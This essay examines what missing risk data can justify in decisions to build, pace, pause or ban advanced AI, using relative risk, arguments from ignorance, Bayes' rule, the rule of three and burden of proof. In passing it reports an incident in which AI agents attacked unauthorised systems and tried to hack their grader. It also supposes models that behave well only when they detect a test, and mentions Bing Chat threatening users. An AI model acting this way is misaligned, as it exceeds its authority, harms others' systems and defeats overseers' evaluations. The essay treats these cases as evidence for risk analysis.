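# What missing risk data can and cannot justify when deciding to build or withhold advanced AI

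## What is being compared, and which data are missing?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people in most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Governments and companies have to decide whether to build such systems and how fast, but nobody has measured how dangerous each choice is. Some people argue that developers should go on because no data show advanced AI to be dangerous, while others argue that developers should stop because no data show it to be safe.

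Hardly anyone holds either argument in so bare a form, but milder versions are common. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, described the statement in its newsletter. From the other direction, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained in January 2026 that some of the people most worried about AI had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the line in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and attacks it as unfair to the worried. Amodei takes the risks seriously himself,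 and his complaint was about how much evidence a drastic measure needs.

### The dispute of 2026

In 2026 the question became political, above all in the United States, as a dispute over pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown; Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. In September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles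 for legislation, including a limit on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants far more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its Eli Lifland (2026) calls for a pause as soon as possible, followed by many years of slowdown under an international agreement. President Donald Trump rejects the whole idea because he says China would benefit most if the United States slowed, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. Congress has done little, and in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) sees a chance of change only once Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

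### Why there is no relative risk for AI

What both arguments lack is a relative risk, the risk under one option divided by the risk under another. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 people exposed to some chemical fall ill, against 10 of 1,000 similar people who never met it. Then

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{20/1000}{10/1000} = 2.$$

A relative risk of 2 means that exposure doubles the risk, provided the exposed and unexposed groups do not differ in some other way that matters, such as age. Even when researchers can calculate this ratio, it does not show how large the risk is, because two cases in a million compared with one in a million also gives 2. Nor does it include benefits, which a doctor would want to know when choosing a drug.

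For AI, the matching figure would be the probability of catastrophe if people build advanced AI, divided by the probability if they withhold it. Catastrophe here means an irreversible disaster for humanity, including extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Withholding means not building a system, or building but not deploying it, either temporarily or permanently. A similar ratio would compare a fast path to advanced AI with a slow one.

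Nobody can compute either for advanced AI. The chemical study had 2,000 people, but there is only one world, and no one can send it down both paths and compare the results. A cautious country can't serve as the unexposed group, because an extinction or a worldwide loss of control would reach that country too. No such catastrophe has occurred, so the count is zero however one divides up the past, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. It is not 1, which would mean that the two paths are equally dangerous. Medical data improve as harms accumulate, because doctors record the early cases and later patients benefit. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

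### Data, evidence and knowledge

Frequency data are counts of how often an outcome followed in comparable past cases. Evidence is broader and includes any observation that should change how probable a claim is. The smell of smoke is evidence of fire even if nobody has counted how often the two occur together. A lack of frequency data therefore doesn't imply a lack of evidence. Knowledge requires more than evidence, since the claim must be true and the person must have grounds strong enough to settle it.

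An incident in 2026 shows how an event can be evidence about catastrophic risk without adding to the count of catastrophes. In what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the count stays at zero. Amodei nevertheless treats the incident as a strong reason to slow down. He argues that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.) His inference also assumes that capability will grow faster than alignment improves, which one incident cannot establish. A sceptic could also say that engineers learn to prevent large failures from small ones, but would then be disputing the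 strength of the evidence while conceding that there is some.

The missing data are also spread unevenly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the reasoning behind the July letter and found measurements for one part of it, the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people, has doubled about every seven months. The evidence is mixed on whether AI is already speeding up its own progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its recent models are improving faster than the earlier trend, but the independent research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP could not rule out the claims that automated research would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, but it found them hard to measure and more dependent on qualitative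 argument. Overall, there are many measurements of what AI systems can do, far fewer of the harm that follows, and none that compare the outcomes of two policies.

The economist Frank Knight gave this kind of ignorance its standard name. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, separated risk from "true uncertainty", in which the probabilities of the possible outcomes are "not capable of measurement". In practice, people can insure against an outcome if they can determine its probability, as The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics' *Frank Hyneman Knight* explains. A fire insurer with 100,000 policies cannot tell which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, so it can treat the losses as a regular cost. Knight argued that firms still make profits under perfect competition because they bear uncertainties that nobody can price in this way.

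In Knight's terms, advanced AI involves uncertainty rather than risk, because no insurer can pool the loss of one world with the survival of many others. Below, "risk" has its everyday meaning of a chance of harm, whether or not anyone can measure it. People can still express a belief about an unmeasured event as a probability, but that number isn't based on a count of cases.

### More than two options

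"Build it or don't" leaves out most of what people actually propose. There are at least five options.

Full speed means no one deliberately limits the growth of capability. The Trump administration's position is close to this but includes some restraint. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, Fortune reported, and officials' concerns delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. In September the administration and a group of companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as a framework, not a law.

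"Pacing" covers a wide range of policies. Amodei insists that it does not mean halting training. One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its future ones. Lifland's group projects that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians of wide distributions from a forecasting model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the effects of two "pacing" policies can differ by a factor of twenty or more. IFP proposes a conditional measure, under which a company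 that crossed a threshold for dangerous kinds of automated research would move computing power and staff to other work. IFP notes that AI might still improve much faster under this measure than it does today.

A pause stops development for a limited time. Lifland wants one to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Development would resume only if negotiations fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Companies have tried short voluntary pauses in 2026.

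An indefinite ban has no end date, though it may have exit conditions, as the Future of Life Institute's statement does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a global ban, would extend it to computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) remarks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

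The last option is to build without deploying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes this from pacing, because capability keeps growing at the same speed while companies hold new models back for testing. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours something like it, with fast progress to the capability and then a brief pause before full deployment. One risk is that a company can use an unreleased model to develop its successor, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent. IFP adds that a widening gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use could concentrate a great deal of power in that company.

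Five options make ten pairs, and each pair has its own relative risk. Proving that full speed is more dangerous than pacing would not show that a ban is safer than pacing.

The options also differ by who takes them, since a pause in one country is not the same as a pause everywhere. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* recounts that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Amodei that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. The signers of the July letter, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, had already given the usual answer, that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei accepts the point for countries, and holds that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China. How much lead is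 enough has not been measured either. When Zilan Qian asked people in Washington, as described in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

### Every path carries risk

None of these options is safe while we wait for data. Bostrom compares the choice to deciding whether to have risky surgery for a fatal disease, and describes it as one between "different risky trajectories". Three terms help sort the dangers.

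Background risk is the risk of death and disaster that would exist without advanced AI, such as the risk of dying of cancer. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other misfortunes at 170,000 a day.

State risk is danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. An asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2040 than by 2030 because there are ten more years in which it could happen. If the chance is $h$ each year, the chance over $T$ years is $1-(1-h)^T$. A hypothetical risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 4.9% over fifty years.

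Step risk comes from making a transition, however long the transition takes. For example, a plane has to land once whether it has flown for one hour or ten, so the risk of landing doesn't depend on the length of the flight.

Background risk is mostly state risk, so it accumulates with every year of delay. Building superintelligence is mostly a step risk, and waiting lowers it only if people use the time to make the step safer. The transition can also involve state risk, because a slow one could prolong a dangerous period in which rival companies run powerful agents they only partly control.

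How the dangers compare depends on whose losses one counts. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom in 2014 judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI, which is a reason not to hurry. In 2026 he considers only the interests of people now alive, and finds that even a high probability of AI catastrophe is often worth accepting. The two positions are compatible because the earlier comparison concerns the survival of humanity, while the later one concerns how long existing people can expect to live. Ordinary deaths, however many, are not a catastrophe in the sense defined above. A fifty-year ban could therefore lower the risk of catastrophe and still shorten the life that a person now aged seventy can expect, if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence would do for medicine.

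## Does missing data count in favour of either side?

People who treat missing data as support for their own side are making an argument from ignorance. Lander University's *The Appeal to Ignorance* gives two forms of it, that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Textbooks usually class both as fallacies, and the working definition of a fallacy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* is an argument that seems better than it really is. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) opens with the old example of arguing that God exists because nobody has proved that he does not, or that God does not exist because nobody has proved that he does. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments has no grounds for rejecting the other, yet their conclusions contradict each other.

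The AI versions make a similar pair. Line 2 in each is a premise that people seldom state.

The argument for going ahead:

1. Nobody has shown that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe.
2. If it would cause a catastrophe, somebody would have shown this by now.
3. So advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe.

The argument for stopping:

1. Nobody has shown that advanced AI would be safe.
2. If it would be safe, somebody would have shown this by now.
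3. So advanced AI would not be safe.

In both arguments line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 together, but not from line 1 alone. Everything therefore depends on line 2, whose general form in *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* is "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". For advanced AI this is hard to believe in either version. Nobody can test a system before somebody builds it, so the system could be dangerous without anyone having shown the danger, or safe without anyone having shown the safety. One can reject both conclusions without contradiction. (A person who says "no proof of safety, so don't build it" may be relying on a rule about who has to prove their case, much as a court can acquit a defendant it suspects. That is a view about what to do, and it needs a separate defence.)

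### When the missing premise is true

Sometimes line 2 holds. If an airport's departure board shows no flight to Lima today, there probably isn't one, because the board lists every flight. Logicians call this the closed world assumption, which *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* explains as the assumption that a search would have found a proof if there were one. Martin Hinton (2018), who writes on informal logic, similarly argues that a lack of evidence against a claim never proves it deductively but can still be a reasonable, revisable ground for believing it.

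The history of "mad cow disease" shows how an argument from ignorance can be used well and how it can go wrong. Cummings (2013), in *Public health reasoning*, says we can trust such an argument only if investigators have good reason to think the available knowledge is complete and have searched all of it. She judges that a 1987 study by Paul Brown and colleagues met both conditions. They had spent 15 years in France investigating scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease of humans, and had also reviewed the world literature. They found no evidence that scrapie passes to people, which Cummings considers a strong reason to believe that it doesn't. British scientists then used this finding, by analogy, to assess the risk from BSE, a new brain disease in cattle. But the study had not examined BSE, which turned out to infect people.

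Ordinary people seem quite good at telling when the conditions hold. Cummings sent 879 members of the public short public health scenarios that varied in how complete the investigators' knowledge was and how thoroughly they had searched it, and the respondents adjusted their judgements accordingly.

The phrase "no evidence" makes this harder because it can mean either that a search found nothing or that nobody has searched. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of the World Health Organization's announcement in April 2020 that there was "currently no evidence" that people who had recovered from COVID-19 and had antibodies were protected from a second infection. Readers could take this to mean that scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they hadn't looked yet. Anyone told that there is no evidence of catastrophic danger from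 AI should ask which the speaker means.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The best-known dispute over these points took place in the spring of 2023. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, published on his blog Marginal Revolution and later reprinted by the Free Press, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can predict the long-term effects of a radical technology. When the printing press was new, nobody foresaw the good or the harm it would bring, and the same goes for fire and fossil fuels. Cowen therefore declines to argue on their own terms with people who predict that AI will probably destroy humanity. "Radical agnosticism is the correct response", he writes, and under it every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He is distressed by people who argue themselves into worrying about extinction. The longer they argue, he thinks, the more they believe that they can predict the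 future, and the gloomier they get, because destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated world that holds together. He sees AI catastrophe as one distant possibility among many and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Cowen's essay in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarised the essay as arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander had seen people reason this way about when advanced AI would arrive, inferring "not soon" from "nobody knows when". He could not work out what the strong version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three possibilities.

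One argument that the danger is small appeals to a low base rate, meaning the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Things hardly ever kill off humanity, so we need strong arguments to move us from a very low estimate, and we have none because the situation is so uncertain. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would say that the danger must be tiny because the situation is so uncertain. There is no base rate for such starships or for AI that surpasses humans. Someone could reply that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestor about a dozen times, and each time the ancestor disappeared. That is a loose reading of human evolution, but he offers it only to show that the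 answer depends on the choice of comparison, and Cowen had given no argument for his.

Another version of the argument counts scenarios, which gives a probability only if the scenarios are equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. If extinction is one of a hundred ways the future could go, it doesn't follow that the chance of extinction is 1%. In the starship example, the crew might be scientists or missionaries, or they might want to buy uranium, or be long dead, and someone could keep adding harmless possibilities until the calculated chance of an attack fell below half a percent. But the crew's behaviour doesn't depend on how finely we divide the list. We could just as easily split "they kill us" into forty methods and make it the most likely outcome.

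In the last version, anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with the early days of the coronavirus. As he tells it, doctors found no studies on whether it could spread between people and reassured the public that there was no evidence it could, though there was also no evidence that it couldn't. He agrees that a lack of evidence often justifies doubt, as with an untested cancer drug, but only because we already know that most substances don't cure cancer.

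Alexander put the probability of extinction from AI at 33% and challenged Cowen to give a number. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, and that this vagueness let Cowen avoid defending either. He added that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability, so anyone who gives a different number needs specific reasons.

Alexander's last rule, that a claim we know nothing about should get 50%, is weaker than the rest of his reply. Suppose we know only that a hidden ball has a single colour. If "it is red", "it is blue" and "it is green" each get 50%, they add up to 150%, which is impossible. The rule's results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, which is the fault he found with counting scenarios. His own 33% estimate doesn't depend on this rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question for a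 long time.

### What Cowen gets right

Alexander's two-step summary is unfair to Cowen, who never wrote that things would be fine. Cowen expected a great many bad disruptions, though he thought the good would considerably outweigh them. He had also funded alignment research through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. His essay contains better arguments than the three that Alexander reconstructed.

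The best of these arguments concerns how far to trust long chains of theory. Cowen mocks the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". Suppose an argument has nine necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all nine hold is $0.8^9$, or about 13%, so each step can look convincing while the conclusion is improbable. A reply to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this attitude as a conservative epistemology, which doubts that abstract arguments can deliver strong conclusions without relevant data. That is a respectable position, and much of science works that way. People worried about AI can answer that their case doesn't need all nine steps because there are several separate routes to disaster, but then they have to defend those routes.

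Cowen's remark about imagination also has merit. If people find it easier to construct stories of destruction than stories of survival, there will be many vivid stories of destruction whether or not destruction is likely, so the number of such stories is weak evidence of how likely it is.

He also anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, and a world that held AI back would also be hard to predict. This does show that uncertainty about AI is not enough by itself to conclude that AI is more dangerous than the alternative.

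All this gives us reason to discount detailed predictions of doom, but it doesn't tell us what to believe instead. Cowen's own claim that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is a long-range prediction about a radical technology, so he ought to be agnostic about it too. He could defend it by pointing to how well earlier technologies turned out, but then he is relying on a base rate and needs a reason to think that advanced AI belongs in the same class as technologies like the printing press.

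In a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reposted in April, Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that people worried about alignment had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper making the case for AI risk. But he didn't think a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show that it is a credible scientific hypothesis that AI systems might seek power against their developers' intentions, so that people would investigate further. In May, Tyler Cowen's post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) linked to an interview in which he said that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case. According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, he also challenged them in that interview to build a mathematical model of the danger.

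The demand for a model was reasonable as a request for better work, but the lack of one was little evidence about the danger itself. Few researchers had tried to write one, so there would probably have been no accepted model in 2023 whether AI was dangerous or not. In 1690, John Locke defined the argument from ignorance as requiring an opponent to accept your proof or produce a better one, which is close to this situation. CNRS's *Argument From Ignorance* quotes his objection that people are not obliged to follow you just because they "know not a better" way.

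### Inferring danger from uncertainty

The opposite mistake is to treat uncertainty as a sign of danger. One side assumes there is no risk until someone proves it, and the other assumes there is risk until someone proves safety. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this swapping of defaults "null hypothesis football". Another reader in the same discussion joked that, for all we know, a fleet of alien warships is on its way to demolish the Earth and advanced AI is our only hope. Nobody can prove otherwise, so if an unrefuted danger were enough to justify fear of building AI, this one would justify fear of not building it.

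A more careful version of the argument is that human beings can live only under narrow conditions and most ways of arranging the matter around us would kill us, so if we have no idea what a superintelligence would do, we should expect the worst. This is no better than counting scenarios, even though it now favours the pessimists, because it assumes that the outcome will be something like a random draw from all the possible arrangements, and ignorance doesn't justify that assumption. Developers train systems, imperfectly, towards behaviour they want, and the real disagreement is over whether the training would still work on a system far more capable than its developers. A person with good reason to think it would fail has an argument for danger, but that argument rests on what they know about training.

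Radical uncertainty limits what a person can consistently believe. Suppose someone says that nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, and grants a 10% chance that further research would rightly convince her that the probability of catastrophe is at least 5%. Her present credence has to equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by their likelihood, so it can't be below 0.5%. Likewise, if she thinks there is a 10% chance that research would rightly bring her down to 50% or lower, she can't now be more than 95% sure of catastrophe. Admitting ignorance therefore rules out near-certainty in either direction, but it leaves a wide range in between that only evidence can narrow.

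Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related complaint in 2026 about how people treat uncertainty over the date of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation dramatically. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* he gives a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred, and says that "no idea when it will happen" is a fair summary. He expects many government ministers to hear this and pick whichever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also find that credible. He also rejects the feeling that uncertainty "gives you permission to delay acting", since the uncertainty will probably last until it is too late to do much. Nor does uncertainty justify assuming an early date, and Ord suspects that some people who work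 on AI safety are betting on one when they should only be insuring against it. Ord is writing about timing, but ministers could treat uncertainty about danger in the same way.

### When a clean record is evidence

How much should an absence of disasters reassure us? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer if we can supply the inputs. Let $D$ mean that a certain type of AI system is dangerous, and $C$ that its record so far is clean. Then

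$$P(D \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(C \mid D)\,P(D) + P(C \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}.$$

Here $P(D \mid C)$ is our credence that the system is dangerous after seeing its clean record. Suppose, for illustration, that our initial credence is 30% and that a safe type of system always has a clean record. Then out of 1,000 types of system, 300 would be dangerous. If a danger would have become apparent by now 10% of the time, 30 of those 300 no longer have clean records. The other 270 still do, as do the 700 safe types. The proportion of dangerous types among those with clean records is 270 out of 970, or about 28%, so the clean record barely lowers our credence. If a danger would have become apparent 80% of the time, only 60 dangerous types still have clean records, and the proportion falls to 60 out of 760, or about 8%.

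| Chance that a danger would have shown itself | Credence in danger after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The top row shows why the textbook examples are so weak. We wouldn't see a teapot too small for any telescope even if it were orbiting the Sun, so not seeing it isn't evidence either way. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that arguments from ignorance are a legitimate kind of reasoning and that the textbook cases are merely weak ones. *Missing data as data* gives a more everyday example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they haven't been burgled, burglary there is at least rare, but if only 10% have answered, we know much less.

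The same arithmetic applies to missing proofs of safety. If the credence in danger starts at 30%, and researchers would have had a 5% chance of proving a safe system safe by now, the lack of a proof raises that credence only to about 31%. If they would have had an 80% chance, it rises to about 68%. Missing data can therefore count for either side, but only to the extent that people have looked in ways likely to find something. If a dangerous system behaves well whenever it detects a test, the chance of discovering the danger is lower, towards the top of the table.

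AI has not caused a catastrophe, but the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which involved unauthorised attacks, is evidence against its safety. If a dangerous type of system were twice as likely as a safe one to produce such an incident, a 30% probability that the system is dangerous would rise to about 46%. Nobody has measured that ratio, and people who disagree about the incident mostly disagree about what the ratio should be.

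### The rule of three

Drug researchers often have to interpret a count of zero. Suppose that $n$ patients independently face the same chance $p$ of a side effect, and none of them suffers it. The chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The method in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* is to find the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

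Under the rule of three, if no events occur in $n$ comparable trials, the upper limit on the event rate is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate of a side effect were above $3/n$, a run of $n$ patients without it would happen less than one time in twenty. For 300 patients, the limit is about 1%. This is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to label a side effect nobody has seen can make the effect look more common than it is.

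None of Alexander's hundred inventions killed everyone. Even if advanced AI were an invention like the others, the rule of three only caps its chance of causing extinction at 3%, which is not "about 0%". Lowering that cap to one in a million would take three million trials without an extinction.

Before anyone uses the rule, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. With AI, one must also ask whether the trials are comparable. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes an argument some people make that safety researchers worried about systems trained with $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, which turned out to be safe, and then about systems trained with $10^{24}$, which were safe too. The record is real, but each new system differs from the earlier ones in the respect that people worry about,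 so the safety of the earlier systems doesn't tell us whether the new one will be safe.

A sceptic can answer that bridges usually creak before they collapse. If AI danger grows gradually with capability, weaker systems should show milder forms of it, so their good behaviour is some evidence about the next model. But if the danger appears only past a threshold, there have been no comparable trials and the rule gives no upper limit. The length of the clean record therefore matters less than whether the change would be gradual or sudden. Reed (2026) interviewed a researcher who expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. The leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control, and the researcher thinks these plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

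Extinction adds a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, however large the risk was. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can count their survival as some evidence that the risk was low. Smaller accidents and near misses don't raise this problem because people live to record them, though somebody has to notice them and companies have to report them.

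## Who should have to prove their case?

A court can acquit a defendant it suspects is guilty because it follows rules about proof. The prosecution has the burden of proof, so it loses if it fails to prove its case. The standard of proof is how strong the proof has to be, usually "beyond reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial and "more likely than not" in a dispute over money. Acquittal is the default option, the outcome if nobody proves anything.

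Any rule about advanced AI also has a default option. Suppose one rule lets companies build it unless a regulator is at least 95% sure that it would cause a catastrophe, and another forbids them to build it until the regulator is at least 95% sure that it wouldn't. Both rules demand strong evidence, but a regulator who puts the probability of catastrophe at 33%, Alexander's figure for extinction, has to allow advanced AI under the first rule and forbid it under the second. The rules disagree in this way for any probability between 5% and 95%.

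Few people in the 2026 dispute are that certain. Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of AI killing all of humanity above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*. With estimates like these, the choice of default largely determines the policy. Some campaigners want to write the default into law. Andrea Miotti, one of them, welcomes a bill to prohibit superintelligence in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The MP Alex Sobel brought the bill to the UK Parliament in September 2026.

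### Deriving the standard from the cost of mistakes

Nothing makes 95% the right standard. One way to choose a better one is to ask what each kind of mistake would cost. A false alarm means restricting a system that would have been safe, and its cost, $F$, includes the medicines and income that people go without. A missed danger means allowing a system that turns out to be dangerous, at a cost of $M$. If $p$ is the probability that the system is dangerous, restricting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and allowing it has an expected cost of $pM$. Restricting is better when

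$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for restricting a system is a $1/(1+9)$, or 10%, chance that it is dangerous. With 100 systems at that threshold, allowing them all would lead to about 10 missed dangers, and restricting them all would lead to about 90 false alarms. These outcomes are equally bad, since $10 \times 9 = 90$.

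| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Restrict if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| One ninth as much | 90% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |
| 999 times as much | 0.1% |

The top row resembles a criminal trial, because most legal systems treat punishing an innocent person as much worse than letting a guilty one go.

Under this formula, requiring regulators to show at least a 10% probability of danger is the same test as requiring developers to show at least a 90% probability of safety. The burden of proof still matters in practice because it determines who has to gather the evidence and who loses if there isn't any. The formula also implies that a good regulator will raise many false alarms. If the threshold is 10%, restricting systems just above it is the right decision even though about nine in ten of them will turn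 out to have been safe.

The formula assumes that a restriction removes the danger completely, but a national ban might only move the work abroad. If a restriction prevents a fraction $r$ of the harm, the threshold becomes $F/(F+rM)$. When $M$ is nine times $F$, the threshold is 10% for a restriction that prevents all of the harm and 25% for one that prevents a third of it. If the restriction makes matters worse, for instance by handing the lead to a more reckless developer, no probability of danger justifies it.

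The formula also treats the decision as final, although a regulator could often wait and learn more. It requires three numbers that nobody has measured. People who agree about the probability of danger can still disagree greatly about $M$, depending on whose losses they count.

Specifying the size of a harm doesn't settle the matter either. According to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a piece hostile to Anthropic, the company supports a draft bill under which regulators would block the release of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. As Zeteo describes it, this limit doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so a regulator could block a model over a 1% chance of such harm or only over a 90% chance.

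### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but insisted that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". These statements are compatible if evidence includes measurements of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, as well as a record of disasters. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on an analysis of that kind. He also objected to the bill's scope, because it selected models by size and cost and so would have covered harmless uses of large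 models and missed dangerous small ones.

A few days before the veto, Li and 16 other researchers had published their own proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", since a law passed without understanding the risks may do more harm than good. They didn't define either phrase. They also called for more transparency from developers and for early warning systems for dangerous capabilities. Their most useful idea was a blueprint setting out in advance which policy should follow if a given capability or harm appeared, because people who disagree about how likely something is can still agree on what to do if it happens.

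The proposal recommended studying marginal risk, the extra risk that an AI model creates compared with existing technology such as search engines. If a would-be poisoner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding with a search engine and a 3 in 1,000 chance with an AI model, the relative risk is 3 and the marginal risk is 2 in 1,000. This measure is sensible for crimes that people already commit. It is less helpful for losing control of a superintelligence, because a search engine poses no such risk. The marginal risk is then the whole risk, which nobody can measure.

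Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that the United States should keep its existing rules for computer systems until it understands the marginal risks of AI. Bommasani and colleagues had reserved their high standard for highly committal policies, but Casado's would block almost any new rule for AI. He cited as false alarms the claim that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and the warning that faked videos would distort the 2024 US election, and he saw little harm from either. Casado has acknowledged his own interest, telling a conference that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias" (Fortune, 2024).

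In the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof can stop anyone from gathering it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about describing a product's dangers in writing, because a court could use the document against the company. A company can therefore be better off not looking for dangers if regulators have to prove them.

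They also argue that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount safety warnings. The method behind the rule of three shows that nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

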